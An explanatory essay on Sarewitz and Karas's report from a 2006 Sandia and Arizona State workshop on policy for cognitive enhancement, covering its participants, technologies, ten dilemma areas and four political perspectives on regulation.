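# Sarewitz and Karas's 2006 report on policy for cognitive enhancement technologies

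## The 2006 workshop and the report that came out of it

*Policy Implications of Technologies for Cognitive Enhancement* (2007), by Daniel Sarewitz and Thomas Karas, is a short American report on what governments might do about technologies that improve human thinking. It summarises a workshop held at Arizona State University on 3–5 May 2006. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, held the workshop jointly with the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research centre. Sarewitz and Karas set out ten areas of dilemma and four political perspectives, which range from leaving enhancement to the market to forbidding much of it. They conclude that no policy will easily reconcile the people who hold these perspectives. But all four camps say they believe in openness, reliable information and public discussion, and Sarewitz and Karas suggest that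 the discussion start with what cognitive enhancement is meant to achieve.

### Terms

Cognitive enhancement means using technology to raise memory, attention, perception, learning or reasoning, especially in people who are not ill. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Converging cognitive enhancements* (2006), define it more briefly as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind". Sarewitz and Karas offer no formal definition, but their list of technologies is broad. It includes teaching methods and caffeine as well as changes to the genes that children inherit. Because almost everyone already accepts schooling and caffeine, hardly anyone can be for or against everything on such a list.

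Enhancing "people who are not ill" is hard to separate from therapy. Karas, writing in *News & Views* (2006), the newsletter of Sandia's Advanced Concepts Group, observed that most of the research addressed the effects of disease or injury, such as Alzheimer's, brain damage, blindness and deafness. But he thought the line between making people "well" and making them "better than well" was fuzzy. A drug developed to treat the memory loss of Alzheimer's disease might also help a healthy student before an exam. And there is no sharp point at which the forgetfulness of old age becomes an illness. A government that pays only for therapy may therefore end up paying for enhancement too, and if a law permits therapy but bans enhancement, someone has to decide which is which in each case.

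Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Transhumanists don't much mind that the line is fuzzy, since they see nothing wrong with crossing it.

American science officials used the term "converging technologies" for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) as a combined means of improving human performance. A memory implant, for example, would need all four. Sarewitz and Karas describe what each field contributes. Nanotechnology supplies finer instruments for studying the brain and new ways of delivering drugs to it. Biology explains how nerve cells and their networks work. Computing processes the signals that pass between brains, sensors and artificial limbs, and lets researchers simulate neural activity. Cognitive science connects the structure of the brain with what a person can remember,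 notice or work out.

### Origins

The idea for the workshop came from a conversation in autumn 2005 between Gerry Yonas, James Canton and Braden Allenby. Yonas was Sandia's principal scientist and a vice president, Canton ran a forecasting firm called the Institute for Global Futures, and Allenby was a professor of engineering at Arizona State who later wrote a book on human enhancement with Sarewitz.

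The three men behind the 2006 workshop had been involved with the subject before. Allenby and Yonas had attended a workshop in 2000, funded by the National Science Foundation, on nanotechnology's possible effects on society, and then a conference on converging technologies in December 2001. Canton and Yonas had a larger part in the conference. The National Science Foundation's report on it, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), lists both among the five people who began planning the event in spring 2001. They had therefore helped launch a government initiative with "improving human performance" in its title.

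Sarewitz was more doubtful. He too had contributed to the 2000 workshop, with Michael Crow, then a senior administrator at Columbia University, where CSPO's forerunner was based. In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, Crow and Sarewitz complained that governments fund research on the assumption that all its effects on society will be good, and that officials excused themselves from preparing for bad effects because nobody can predict where science will go. They argued that governments can prepare without accurate predictions by relying on background knowledge, attention to what is happening now, a capacity to learn from experience, and institutions sturdy enough to adapt. For example, insurers can spread the cost of illness over a large population because they do not know who will fall ill. Sensors that forecast each person's health would weaken that arrangement, and a government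 can foresee that problem years ahead without knowing which sensor will arrive or when.

The 2006 workshop applied this thinking to the brain. Sarewitz and Karas admit that most of the technologies were still speculative, but they see this as an opportunity. They argue that a society that starts talking early might avoid the bitter politics and poor regulation that tend to follow when it reacts late. They call the early approach "anticipatory and adaptive governance". The argument is reasonable, but it has a drawback they do not discuss at length. People who debate imaginary devices may settle their opinions on ones that are never built and give little thought to the technologies that actually arrive.

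The organisers also believed they had found a gap in the work on enhancement. Philosophers and bioethicists had written a great deal about whether enhancement was right or wrong. Karas wrote in the Advanced Concepts Group's newsletter that fewer people had worked out how these ethical disputes would affect policy decisions about which research to support, which uses to regulate, what to tell the public about risks, and how to handle international trade in enhancement products.

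The workshop's host, Sandia National Laboratories, is a weapons laboratory, but its Advanced Concepts Group, which Yonas founded in 1999, covered topics from border security to pandemic flu. Sandia's *Site History* (2003) calls the group the lab's "technical think tank". The workshop was also relevant to Sandia's own research. A team there was building software models of human thinking, and one of its members, Wendy Shaneyfelt, took part in the workshop. She led a separate effort that produced seven ethical principles for such systems, which the laboratory announced in *Ethics and cognitive research* (2007). The Advanced Concepts Group and the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation funded the workshop.

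### The authors and the date

Sarewitz, who directed CSPO, trained as a geologist and did fieldwork in the Philippines, Argentina and Tajikistan before moving into science policy. From 1989 to 1993 he worked in Congress, first as a science fellow and then as a consultant to the House science committee, where he was also the chairman's principal speechwriter. His books, including *Frontiers of Illusion* (1996), are about the relation between scientific research and social benefit.

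Karas, a political scientist, spent 13 years at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until Congress closed it at the end of 1995. He worked there mostly on space policy, missile defence and arms control. He joined Sandia in 1996 and the Advanced Concepts Group at its start, and he coordinated the workshop. Both men had spent years explaining technology to legislators, and neither was a neuroscientist or an ethicist. Their report accordingly devotes much more space to who should decide what than to how the brain works.

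Some catalogues date the report to 2006 and others to 2007. Its number, SAND2006-7909, is from Sandia's 2006 series, but the printing date on its cover is February 2007. Work on it was under way in the summer of 2006, since its table of technologies cites web pages accessed on 22 August, and Karas had promised the report for early autumn. Another Sandia report, *Investigating Surety Methodologies for Cognitive Systems* (2006), by Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues, is numbered 6895 and was printed in November 2006. Sandia therefore probably assigned number 7909 late in the year and printed the report a couple of months later. CSPO's *Library* lists it under 2006 with both authors, while Sandia's online catalogue lists only Karas.

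### Who came, and how they argued

The report lists 26 participants. They included James Hughes, author of *Citizen Cyborg* and executive director of an institute affiliated with the World Transhumanist Association. Adam Keiper was managing editor of *The New Atlantis*, a Washington journal on the ethics and politics of science, and a fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center. Martha Farah, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had helped establish neuroethics, the study of moral questions that brain science raises. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California was designing electronic replacements for damaged brain tissue. Erik Parens, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, had edited a well-known volume on enhancement. Joshua Schulman advised the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, on neuroscience, including a programme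 to help intelligence analysts.

The participants held a real range of opinions but came from a narrower range of occupations. At least ten of the 26 worked for Sandia or Arizona State. All were based in the United States, and nearly all were academics, laboratory staff or people from research and policy institutes. No one came from a drug company, a school or a patients' organisation. Canton, who took part in the original conversation, is not on the list of participants.

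According to Karas in the newsletter, the organisers asked participants to examine the issues from one of four assigned perspectives, whether or not they held that view, in full sessions and in smaller groups. One reason was that there were not enough "true believers" in each school. Karas also thought the results were better than a debate between opposing positions would have produced. He reported that participants were mostly willing to set their own opinions aside and could look for what was reasonable in a position they did not have to defend as their own.

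An exercise like this is good at producing the best case for each position. An outsider arguing for a free market in enhancement, for example, has to find reasons that would persuade other outsiders, and may notice tensions that a committed advocate would overlook. The exercise cannot show how many people hold each view, or whether they would recognise the resulting policies as their own.

Karas's newsletter article shows that the organisers gave the workshop participants four perspectives, though Sarewitz and Karas write in the report that they "identified" them, which makes them sound like a result. The authors later renamed three of the perspectives: techno-optimism became managed technological optimism, techno-pessimism became managed technological skepticism, and cultural conservatism became human essentialism. Because the division into four was part of the workshop's design, participants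 could refine it, but the workshop did not test whether three or six perspectives would fit public opinion better.

The other limit concerns the participants' agreement on information and discussion. Karas reported that the people presenting the different perspectives all seemed to want a better understanding of the technologies. But they were mostly scholars who had accepted an invitation to a three-day discussion, so they may have been expressing their own interest in information rather than that of the people they represented. A real campaigner for a ban, or a real seller of memory pills, might care less about open deliberation. The report does not describe the role assignment and attributes no argument to any named participant, so a reader who has only the report cannot tell how seriously to take the agreement.

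### The technologies

The workshop reviewed the technologies only to give the participants a common starting point. Sarewitz and Karas put the review into a table that lists the technologies roughly from least to most invasive. A condensed version follows.

| Technology | What it might improve |
|---|---|
| Teaching methods, learning software | Memory, learning, knowledge, decision-making |
| Software assistants, interfaces that adapt to the user's brain signals, augmented reality | Storing and finding information, analysing decisions, perception |
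| Transcranial magnetic stimulation (magnetic pulses through the skull) | Speed of reasoning by analogy |
| Drugs, including guanfacine, ampakines, caffeine and modafinil | Attention, learning, working memory, long-term memory |
| Implants in the peripheral nerves, and stimulation of the vagus nerve | Sensory perception, recognition memory |
| Implants in the cortex | Perception, remote control of robots, links to computers |
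| Implants in the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories | Memory |
| Embryo choice and changes to inherited genes | Scores on intelligence tests |

Sarewitz and Karas warn that the references are only illustrations, that the way people apply a technology can change how invasive it is, that some items might never enhance anyone's thinking, and that the benefits in the right-hand column are speculative to varying degrees. The last row needs that final warning most. Its only reference is a 1999 paper on mice that learned and remembered better after scientists altered a gene, and Sarewitz and Karas say that such a result may or may not foreshadow people with higher IQs. The row also puts two different procedures under the heading "genetic engineering". Embryo choice means testing several embryos from fertility treatment and implanting a preferred one. It doesn't alter any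 genes, so the mouse experiment has little bearing on it.

Two decades later, the invasiveness of these technologies has turned out to be a poor guide to the order in which they arrived. Modafinil's status has barely changed. American doctors prescribe it for the sleepiness that comes with narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work, and healthy people who take it to concentrate are using it outside its approved purposes. Ampakines, which strengthen the response of a receptor that nerve cells use to signal to one another, were among the drugs that people hoped in 2006 would improve long-term memory, but the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any by 2025.

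Embryo choice, listed at the bottom of the table, is already available. In 2025, American companies including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offered fertility patients scores that rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. The gain is probably small, because the scores capture only part of the inherited differences between people and a couple usually has only a few embryos to compare.

Hippocampal implants are still limited to research and therapy. The table's reference for them is a 2005 book co-edited by Berger, the leading advocate of the idea, who attended the workshop. *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory* (2026), in Penn Today, reports that Michael Kahana and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania are "closer than ever" to an AI-guided device for treating memory loss. Implants that link the brain to a computer are further along, and some patients now use them for long periods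 and at home. Yet Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds the safety evidence fragmented, with small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and does not conclude that any type of implant is generally safe. Accepting that uncertainty may be sensible for a patient with paralysis, but much less so for a healthy person who wants a better memory.

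## The dilemmas and scenarios the workshop raised

Sarewitz and Karas sort the workshop's concerns into ten overlapping areas, which they treat very unevenly. "Science and democracy" gets more than a page, "equity and justice" consists of seven questions and one statement, and "freedom and control" takes up three sentences. The ten areas are about who decides on enhancement, who gains from it, the combined effects of many separate choices, and what nobody can know in advance.

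### Who decides

Sarewitz and Karas criticize a familiar argument against political control of science. According to this argument, knowledge is good in itself because it lets people act more effectively, even though some people misuse it. Nobody can predict in detail where research will lead, so a government that tries to direct it will fail. On this view, scientists should choose their own problems, and opposition to research on enhancement comes from irrational fear, which education can cure.

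Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the classic version of the point about prediction in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He recalled appearing on a BBC programme with Bertrand Russell in January 1945. When asked, neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

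Sarewitz and Karas accept that science is unpredictable, but they see this as a reason to give outsiders a say in its direction. If nobody knows what enhancement will do, scientists don't know either. A neuroscientist who expects a memory implant to improve people's lives and a parent who expects it to ruin them are both guessing, and there is no reason to call only the parent irrational. Scientists also have an interest in the hopeful guess, because it helps their research. Enhancement could affect everyone, and taxpayers fund much of the work, so everyone has some claim to a say. Sarewitz and Karas add that outsiders already influence the direction of science, since elected officials, civil servants and sometimes voters decide where the money goes.

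This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists can foresee the results better than other people, but it is less convincing against Polanyi, who thought that even Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb. If voters are just as ignorant, giving them control does not help them choose well. Supporters of democratic control therefore need to explain how voters could steer science without predicting its results.

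Sarewitz and Michael Crow had argued that governments can prepare without accurate predictions. Sarewitz later proposed a method for doing so with David Guston, a political scientist who also attended the workshop. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) point to the Federal Reserve, which changes interest rates slightly and watches what happens. They wanted research programmes to work the same way, with social scientists studying the effects and consulting the public while the research was still under way. The approach depends on mistakes being small enough to reverse, which is plausible for a drug trial but much less so for a genetic change that children will pass on to their own children.

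Polanyi also excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and some of the software in Sarewitz and Karas's table came from a DARPA programme with a definite purpose. He accepted that a society could stop a whole branch of science. His argument therefore counts against telling geneticists what to discover, but it does not show that a ban on altering inherited genes would fail.

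Sarewitz and Karas's most concrete suggestion here is a "Red Team" of technical experts to imagine how the research might turn out badly. The term is military. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, written for the Pentagon, applies it to people who play the adversary or devil's advocate to challenge an organisation's norms. The idea suits the problem, because the people who promote a technology usually have more money and better information than its critics. But Sarewitz and Karas give it one sentence and don't say who would appoint or pay the experts, or whether anyone would have to answer them. Technical experts would probably also be better at spotting side effects than at foreseeing changes in schools or hiring.

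Using enhancement technologies raises a different problem from researching them. Governments already limit what adults may do to their own minds through drug laws, and Sarewitz and Karas ask where governments will set the limits as the options multiply. Current limits don't closely match drugs' effects on the mind. The report's table lists both caffeine and modafinil as aids to attention, but only modafinil needs a prescription.

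People also disagree about how fast cognitive enhancement should develop. Anyone with a failing memory has good reason to want quick results, and research agencies tend to value speed for its own sake. Sarewitz and Karas reply that institutions learn by trial and error and probably learn better when innovation is slower. They think the case for deliberation may be especially strong here, because people organised their political and economic institutions around the abilities that might change. They give no example of a technology that society handled better because it developed slowly. And since enhancement is hard to separate from therapy, a government that delays one may delay the other.

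### Who gains

If companies sell enhancements, the rich will probably buy more of them. Sarewitz and Karas ask whether this would entrench their existing advantages. The enhanced might discriminate against the unenhanced, and people who would rather not take enhancements might feel they had to. Or a fearful, envious majority might discriminate against an enhanced minority. Both kinds of discrimination could happen at once if the enhanced did most of the hiring and the unenhanced had most of the votes.

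In the newsletter of Sandia's Advanced Concepts Group, Karas linked such outcomes to how much the government intervenes. He thought that with little intervention, the wealthy might increase their advantage and unenhanced people might be stigmatized as subnormal. Extensive intervention might spread the benefits more fairly, but it might also push popular products into an unregulated black market.

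Enhancement could also reduce inequality. The public might demand it as an entitlement, and it might help people who now struggle to compete. Workshop participants imagined a world in which enhancement raised the poor and malnourished to the level of the affluent. The report describes this scenario in half a sentence and doesn't explain how people who cannot get enough food would get cognitive enhancers. The effect on inequality would depend largely on the price and on who benefits most. A cheap pill that worked mainly for people with poor memories would reduce inequality, while an expensive embryo test for fertility patients would be more likely to increase it.

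Children cannot consent to enhancement, so Sarewitz and Karas ask whether parents may decide for them. They also ask whether people alive today should choose the traits of later generations, and whether a generation that forbids enhancement might be depriving its descendants of abilities they have a right to. On that view, a generation that does nothing also makes a choice for them.

The objection about consent is easier to make against altering an embryo's genes than against choosing an embryo. Someone can complain that their parents altered their genes. But someone whose parents picked one embryo out of five would not exist if they had picked another, so it is hard to say that the choice left that person worse off.

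### What separate choices add up to

Sarewitz and Karas argue that better memories or higher intelligence for individuals will not automatically make a better society. They compare this to driving, which people do to get somewhere quickly but which causes gridlock and dirty air when enough of them do it.

The comparison works because each driver slows down all the others and doesn't have to compensate them. Enhancement works the same way when people compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose 100 students apply for ten scholarships, and all of them take a drug that raises their marks by the same amount. The same ten students win, and all 100 have paid for the drug and risked its side effects. Economists call this kind of advantage positional, because its value depends on having more of it than other people. Other benefits do not cancel out. If the drug helps a chemist find a new antibiotic,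 patients gain even if every other chemist took it too.

Sparrow's *Enhancement and obsolescence* describes an "enhanced rat race" in which people enhance themselves and then find that those born a few years later have far greater powers. He says the argument does not apply to every enhancement, since it depends partly on how far the benefits are positional. The University of Cape Town's *Just dope it* (2025) describes an "academic arms race" in which researchers compete on publication counts and grant applications. If they all took a drug to write more papers, the number of grants would not increase, and the extra papers might not add to knowledge.

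The IEET, which James Hughes directed, published the opposite view. Its *Smart Policy* cites a study in which one additional IQ point was associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women, and suggests that many individual enhancements could have an even greater effect on society. The income figures can't show this, because if a cleverer applicant earns more by getting a job that someone else would have had, much of the gain is the other person's loss. Its better evidence comes from economic models of lead in drinking water, which predict significant effects from a change of even a few IQ points. But *Smart Policy* assumes that adding a few points would do as much good as losing them does harm, even though protecting children from a poison is different from improving a healthy brain.

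Sarewitz and Karas admit that nobody knows what would happen if many people enhanced themselves at once. The traffic comparison shows only that gains for individuals can fail to add up to a gain for the group. It doesn't justify prohibition, since cities usually manage congestion without banning cars. They conclude that a person's right to enhance is likely to conflict with what the wider community wants, a point Sarewitz later developed at greater length.

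Countries could face the same problem as drivers. Sarewitz and Karas suggest that some democracies might regulate enhancement strictly while authoritarian governments dropped all controls to gain an advantage. The democracies might then feel forced to follow, whatever their ethical objections. Sarewitz and Karas call the analogy with arms races obvious but do not work it out. The example below does so with made-up numbers that are not from their report.

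Countries A and B each start with 3 points. A country that enhances its people loses 1 point because of the expense, health risks and social conflict. If only one country enhances, it gains 2 points from its lead and the other loses 2. A's total comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A enhances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by enhancing. If B enhances, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by enhancing. So A does better by enhancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both enhance and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both held back.

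For this result to hold, the enhancement must work, or at least be believed to work. If a country knows it doesn't, it should hold back, because enhancing alone would lose it 1 point and leave it with 2. The advantage must also be relative. If enhancement made each country 2 points better off regardless of what the other did, both would end up with 4 and neither would regret it. Finally, there must be no enforceable agreement. A treaty that reliably took 2 points from any country that enhanced would make holding back the better choice for both. Such a treaty would be hard to police, because finding out who is taking a pill is harder than counting missiles.

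The authoritarian government that Sarewitz and Karas have in mind doesn't fit the table well. If its rulers don't care about the 1-point loss from enhancing, they get 3 whether both countries enhance or both hold back, so they would gain nothing from a treaty. A race in genetic enhancement would also be slow, because a country that altered embryos would wait about twenty years for its first enhanced adults. Its rivals could use that time to negotiate.

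### What nobody can know in advance

Sarewitz and Karas doubt that people assessing cognitive enhancement can safely assume that their basic values will stay roughly the same, because enhancement acts on the minds that hold those values. People who assess new technologies usually make this assumption. The report's example is identity. Societies attach rights to the self, and people whose minds worked differently might have a different idea of what a self is. Today's norms may therefore be a poor guide to what enhanced people will think is right.

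That seems correct, but it is hard to act on. Sarewitz and Karas do not say how much memory or attention would have to change to shift anyone's ethics. They advise putting ethical claims in context, for example by considering effects on the community as well as on the individual. People also could not settle the matter by waiting to see what enhanced people think, because if a drug made its users more favourable to drugs, their approval would be partly an effect of the drug.

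In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, asks what standard anyone could use to judge an imagined future of enhanced people. He finds the idea of a fixed human nature historically implausible, and today's values may no longer apply by then. Telling future people what is good for them is paternalistic, but leaving everything to their choices means giving up on ethical judgement. He would rather ask why people should accept a particular technological promise now. They can answer that with the values they already have, which is enough for a legislator voting on a research budget.

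People also disagree about what enhancement would change. Some see it as the latest in a long series of efforts to extend human powers, like farming, eyeglasses and schools. Sarewitz and Karas sum up this view as "I am, therefore I enhance". Others think that what makes people human is something that has persisted through all those changes, such as the emotional sources of a satisfying life. Nordmann rejects the comparison with farming. He argues that farming and plumbing made the world more manageable for people with limited abilities without removing those limits. But he also notes that eyeglasses stop working when their owner takes them off. A dose of modafinil wears off too, so the appeal to history is more convincing for drugs than for inherited genes.

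The last of the ten areas, sociocultural risk, includes the workshop's gloomiest scenario, in which people become addicted to recreations that combine enhancement with virtual reality. This scenario is as short as the one about the poor catching up. The race between nations takes up a paragraph, and the scenarios of discrimination are only questions. None of the scenarios includes dates, probabilities or an account of how the world would get there. Some participants thought the greatest risk was slowing the technology down, while others thought it was letting it advance unchecked.

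Sarewitz and Karas have better support for their claim that large technological changes have always helped some groups and destabilised others. Sarewitz and Woodhouse, in *Small Is Powerful*, give two examples of labour-saving machines in cotton farming. The cotton gin, invented in the late eighteenth century, allowed planters in the American South to grow far more cotton, and they imported more slaves to do the work. A century and a half later, the mechanical cotton picker nearly ended the demand for field workers. It destroyed the jobs of millions of black sharecroppers and set off a thirty-year migration to the northern cities.

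### The case for starting early

Sarewitz and Karas write that the prospect of enhancement makes these questions "urgent", a page after they admit that most of the technologies are speculative. The two statements are compatible if the urgent task is to start discussion rather than settle rules for devices that don't exist. Starting now would help avoid the bad politics of a late reaction.

Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, found that scholars of science and society had largely ignored nanotechnology in the 1990s and took it up only when federal grants appeared in about 2001. By then officials had promised a technological revolution, the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned of human extinction, and the public debate had taken shape without the scholars. Over roughly the next four years the National Science Foundation committed about $10 million to research on the social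 implications, less than 0.4% of the $2.7 billion that the government spent on nanotechnology. An early start matters most for decisions about funding, because when a government funds a line of research for a decade, the people whose careers and companies it created will resist a change of direction.

Nordmann objects that people who make such arguments slide from "if" to "then". They suppose that a technology might be possible, then conclude that society has to prepare for it at once. He thinks ethical concern is a scarce resource and that imagined enhancements draw it away from technologies that are already changing people's lives. He points out that with global warming, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it.

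Adam Keiper, who had attended the workshop, made a similar complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology in *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis in 2007. He also noticed that social scientists were excited to try out their methods with government money. That is awkward for Sarewitz and Karas, who discount scientists' optimism partly because scientists benefit from it, since experts on science policy also benefit from early discussions of science policy.

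Eight years after the workshop, Schick (2014) wrote in *Lessons for the Future?* that few of the technologies under debate had yet raised the ethical questions bioethicists were discussing. That is still true of memory implants for healthy people, but not of embryo selection, because companies now rank embryos by predicted intelligence. Parents and regulators now have to make decisions about embryo selection, but Sarewitz and Karas gave the rights of parents and future generations one short paragraph.

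## Four political perspectives and the policies each would adopt

People with different politics would resolve the ten areas of dilemma differently, so Sarewitz and Karas work out what four groups would want from government. The groups disagree about how much government should intervene and whether there is a fixed human nature that technology could damage.

### Laissez-faire

People with the laissez-faire perspective put individual choice first. They hold individuals, rather than the government, responsible for what they do to their own minds, and they trust the market to develop and distribute the technologies. They expect competition to raise human abilities to new levels and make people more varied. They also think economies of scale and trickle-down will spread the benefits beyond a small group.

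In the newsletter, Karas wrote that on this view the government should do little or nothing. The final report gives it a larger role. The government would watch for unfair subsidies by other governments, stop companies from using patents to block innovation, and stop enhanced people from using non-market means to hold others back. It would run a clearinghouse where consumers could look up test results and complaints, and it would shield companies from liability if they withdrew a product after problems came to light. It would regulate a technology only when there was clear evidence of harm.

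The liability shield is the weakest of these policies. People who want less regulation often point out that customers can sue a company that harms them, which gives the company a reason to test its products before selling them. With the shield, a company could sell a poorly tested product, wait for complaints and withdraw it without compensating anyone. The clearinghouse would then publish many complaints but few test results.

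Sarewitz and Karas don't discuss this problem, but they do say that liability limits, patents and rules for children raise dilemmas for laissez-faire advocates. These advocates may also disagree about how far government should fund research and ensure safety. Children are an especially hard case for a view based on individual choice because their parents would be choosing for them.

### Managed technological optimism

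Optimists expect great benefits from enhancement but don't think the market will deliver them by itself. They worry that companies will have a commercial reason to label ordinary abilities as deficient. A company that sells a memory drug, for example, would gain if doctors began to treat forgetting names as a disorder. Optimists still accept that risk is unavoidable in a technological society, and they would rather err towards private choice than public control.

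An optimistic government would fund research, improve patent rules and join international agreements. It would also gather information and bring usually excluded groups into the public discussion. Optimists distrust rigid regulation because they think technology changes too fast for it. They expect governments, businesses and campaign groups to negotiate continually over each new problem, and they care more about that process than about any particular policy.

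Sarewitz and Karas see a tension in this position, since the public may not share its optimism. They say that in the United States, political and economic elites have done more than broad public opinion to keep policy favourable to innovation. An optimist who lost the public debate would have to give up either the technology or the commitment to democracy.

Optimists also want the government to ensure that enhancements work, even though they consider regulation blunt and ineffective. To do this, the government would probably need the power to keep useless drugs off the market.

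### Managed technological skepticism

Skeptics think the quality of life depends more on a society's institutions than on its technologies. They doubt that higher IQs would necessarily make a better society, since cleverer people may not be wiser. They think reducing the number of people without health insurance would do more for human performance than cognitive enhancement would. They also expect elites to take most of the benefits, so they want a wider range of people to count as experts. When in doubt, they prefer regulation and restraint.

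Sarewitz and Karas give the skeptics a long and specific list of policies to consider:

- The country would spend several years discussing enhancement before the government made new or larger commitments to research.
- A new independent office would assess the social effects of each technology, perhaps on the model of the Office of Technology Assessment, where Karas had worked.
- The government would fund permanent research on the social implications and cut funding for enhancement research with direct military uses.
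- Regulators would supervise experiments on people more closely, strengthen independent oversight of clinical trials, and improve the reporting of side effects after a drug goes on sale.
- Scientists who applied for federal money would have to analyse the risks and support any claim of social benefit.
- International agreements would protect poor countries from exploitation and from falling further behind.

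Congress has been cautious about anything like the new office. According to *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supporters of the old office tried many times to revive it after 1995. Congress instead had its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, run pilot studies starting in 2002, and in November 2008 asked it to set up a permanent assessment function.

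The years of national reflection are harder to defend than the new office. Skeptics want to understand a technology's likely effects, but Sarewitz and Karas acknowledge that those effects may be unpredictable. The less predictable they are, the less people can learn by discussing them in advance. Sarewitz and Karas do not raise this objection. They describe difficulties within each of the other three perspectives but none specific to skepticism, the perspective closest to their own earlier work.

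The skeptics hold a milder view than the "techno-pessimists" of Karas's newsletter article. The techno-pessimists thought the risks outweighed the promised benefits and wanted to keep enhancements off the market until someone demonstrated a net benefit. Skeptics want time and evidence before the country commits to enhancement, but they haven't decided that it is harmful. Sarewitz and Karas use the old label once in the passage about skeptics, calling them "the pessimists".

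### Human essentialism

Essentialists believe that humans have an essence, whether God-given or evolved, that technology should not modify. They see this essence as more fundamental than the values of the other three groups, which they regard as products of modern democratic societies. They judge human welfare more by the good of the family and community than by individual autonomy. They consider accepting limits a virtue and disgust a legitimate reason to object to a technology.

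The change of name from "cultural conservatism" allows the category to include European social liberals as well as American cultural conservatives. The conservatives believe that God gave people their nature, while the liberals defend a human dignity that culture has constructed. Sarewitz and Karas admit that the two traditions are hard to reconcile. The difference could affect policy. A culturally constructed idea of dignity can change, so the liberals might eventually accept an enhancement that the conservatives would always reject.

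Essentialists might seek a constitutional amendment to protect human dignity. They would ban chimeras, which mix cells from different species, and cyborgs, which combine a person with a machine. They would regulate treatments for the sick less strictly than enhancements for the healthy, and would not decide by weighing risks against benefits. They would put non-scientists who shared their views on research funding committees and favour nanotechnology and computing over biotechnology. They would make agreements with like-minded countries to keep out enhanced people from elsewhere, and use taxes and subsidies to cancel any economic advantage other countries gained from enhancement.

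Sarewitz and Karas's claim that chimeras and cyborgs are both "definitionally clear" is doubtful. A patient with brain electrodes to control Parkinson's disease is arguably a cyborg, and Sarewitz and Karas say only that prostheses wired to the brain "might not be acceptable". The barrier to migrants is a more serious problem because it would exclude people for genetic changes their parents made before they were born, which fits badly with a policy meant to protect human dignity.

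### A memory pill under each perspective

Suppose a company has developed a pill that modestly improves memory in healthy adults. Short trials have found few side effects, but nobody knows its effects over twenty years. This example does not come from Sarewitz and Karas, and the answers in the table are inferences from the policies they describe.

| | Who may sell it? | Who may take it? | What must the company show first? | Who pays? |
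|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Any company | Any adult; advocates disagree about children | Nothing, but the clearinghouse publishes test results and complaints | The buyer |
| Managed optimism | Any company that cooperates with monitoring | Any adult, with help for those who can't afford it | That the pill works and has no serious known risks | The buyer, with some public money for research and access |
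| Managed skepticism | A company whose pill has passed independently supervised trials | Adults, if public discussion supports it | Safety, a plan to track side effects, and evidence for any claimed social benefit | The buyer; public money goes first to wider health insurance |
| Human essentialism | A company that sells it only as a treatment | People with an illness that affects memory | That it treats an illness; a good safety record would not open it to healthy people | Patients or their insurers; no public money for enhancement |

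American law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so Congress would have to loosen the law to adopt the laissez-faire policy. Optimists and skeptics might eventually allow the same pill on the same terms. The main difference is that optimists would allow sales and watch the results, while skeptics would hold the discussion first.

The essentialist ban would be hard to enforce, since no sharp line separates the forgetfulness of old age from illness.

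### Weak and strong intervention

Karas's newsletter article also compares the possible results of weak and strong government intervention. This is a shortened version of the table in it.

| Intervention | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New opportunities for health and personal development; competition picks out the best products; people do better at work and the economy gains | Short-term sales determine research; companies oversell products and understate risks; the rich pull further ahead; unenhanced people face stigma and pressure to conform |
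| Strong | Open public deliberation; protection from false claims and hidden risks; more research on disease; fairer distribution | The United States loses ground in world markets; popular products go underground; people miss chances to go beyond "normal"; government overrides individual choice |

Karas concluded that a passive government would affect the outcome as much as an active one, although the effects would be hard to predict. The table shows that the same policy can appear as both a benefit and a harm. For example, if a government moves research money from enhancement to disease, it helps patients but hurts healthy people who wanted better memories.

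But "strong intervention" covers policies with opposite aims. An optimistic government might spend heavily to develop the memory pill, while an essentialist one would ban it for healthy people. The possible effects also differ, because a ban could not distribute the pill's benefits more fairly and a research programme would not drive it underground. The four perspectives are therefore a better guide to policy than the amount of intervention.

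### The search for common ground

Sarewitz and Karas use two graphs to look for an "option space", where people with different perspectives could support the same action. The horizontal axis of both graphs represents views of human nature, from the belief that culture and technology shape what it means to be human to the belief in a fixed human essence. In the first graph, the vertical axis runs from "emergent governance", in which rules develop through dealings among many groups, to "prescriptive governance", in which the government sets them. The four perspectives are so far apart on this graph that Sarewitz and Karas find no apparent option space for policy.

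The second graph replaces the type of governance with a scale from elite decision-making to "pluralistic democratic discourse". Here Sarewitz and Karas do find common ground among the four groups, which all say they want transparency, reliable information and informed public discussion. Laissez-faire advocates and essentialists tend to call this "education", while optimists and skeptics call it "democratization".

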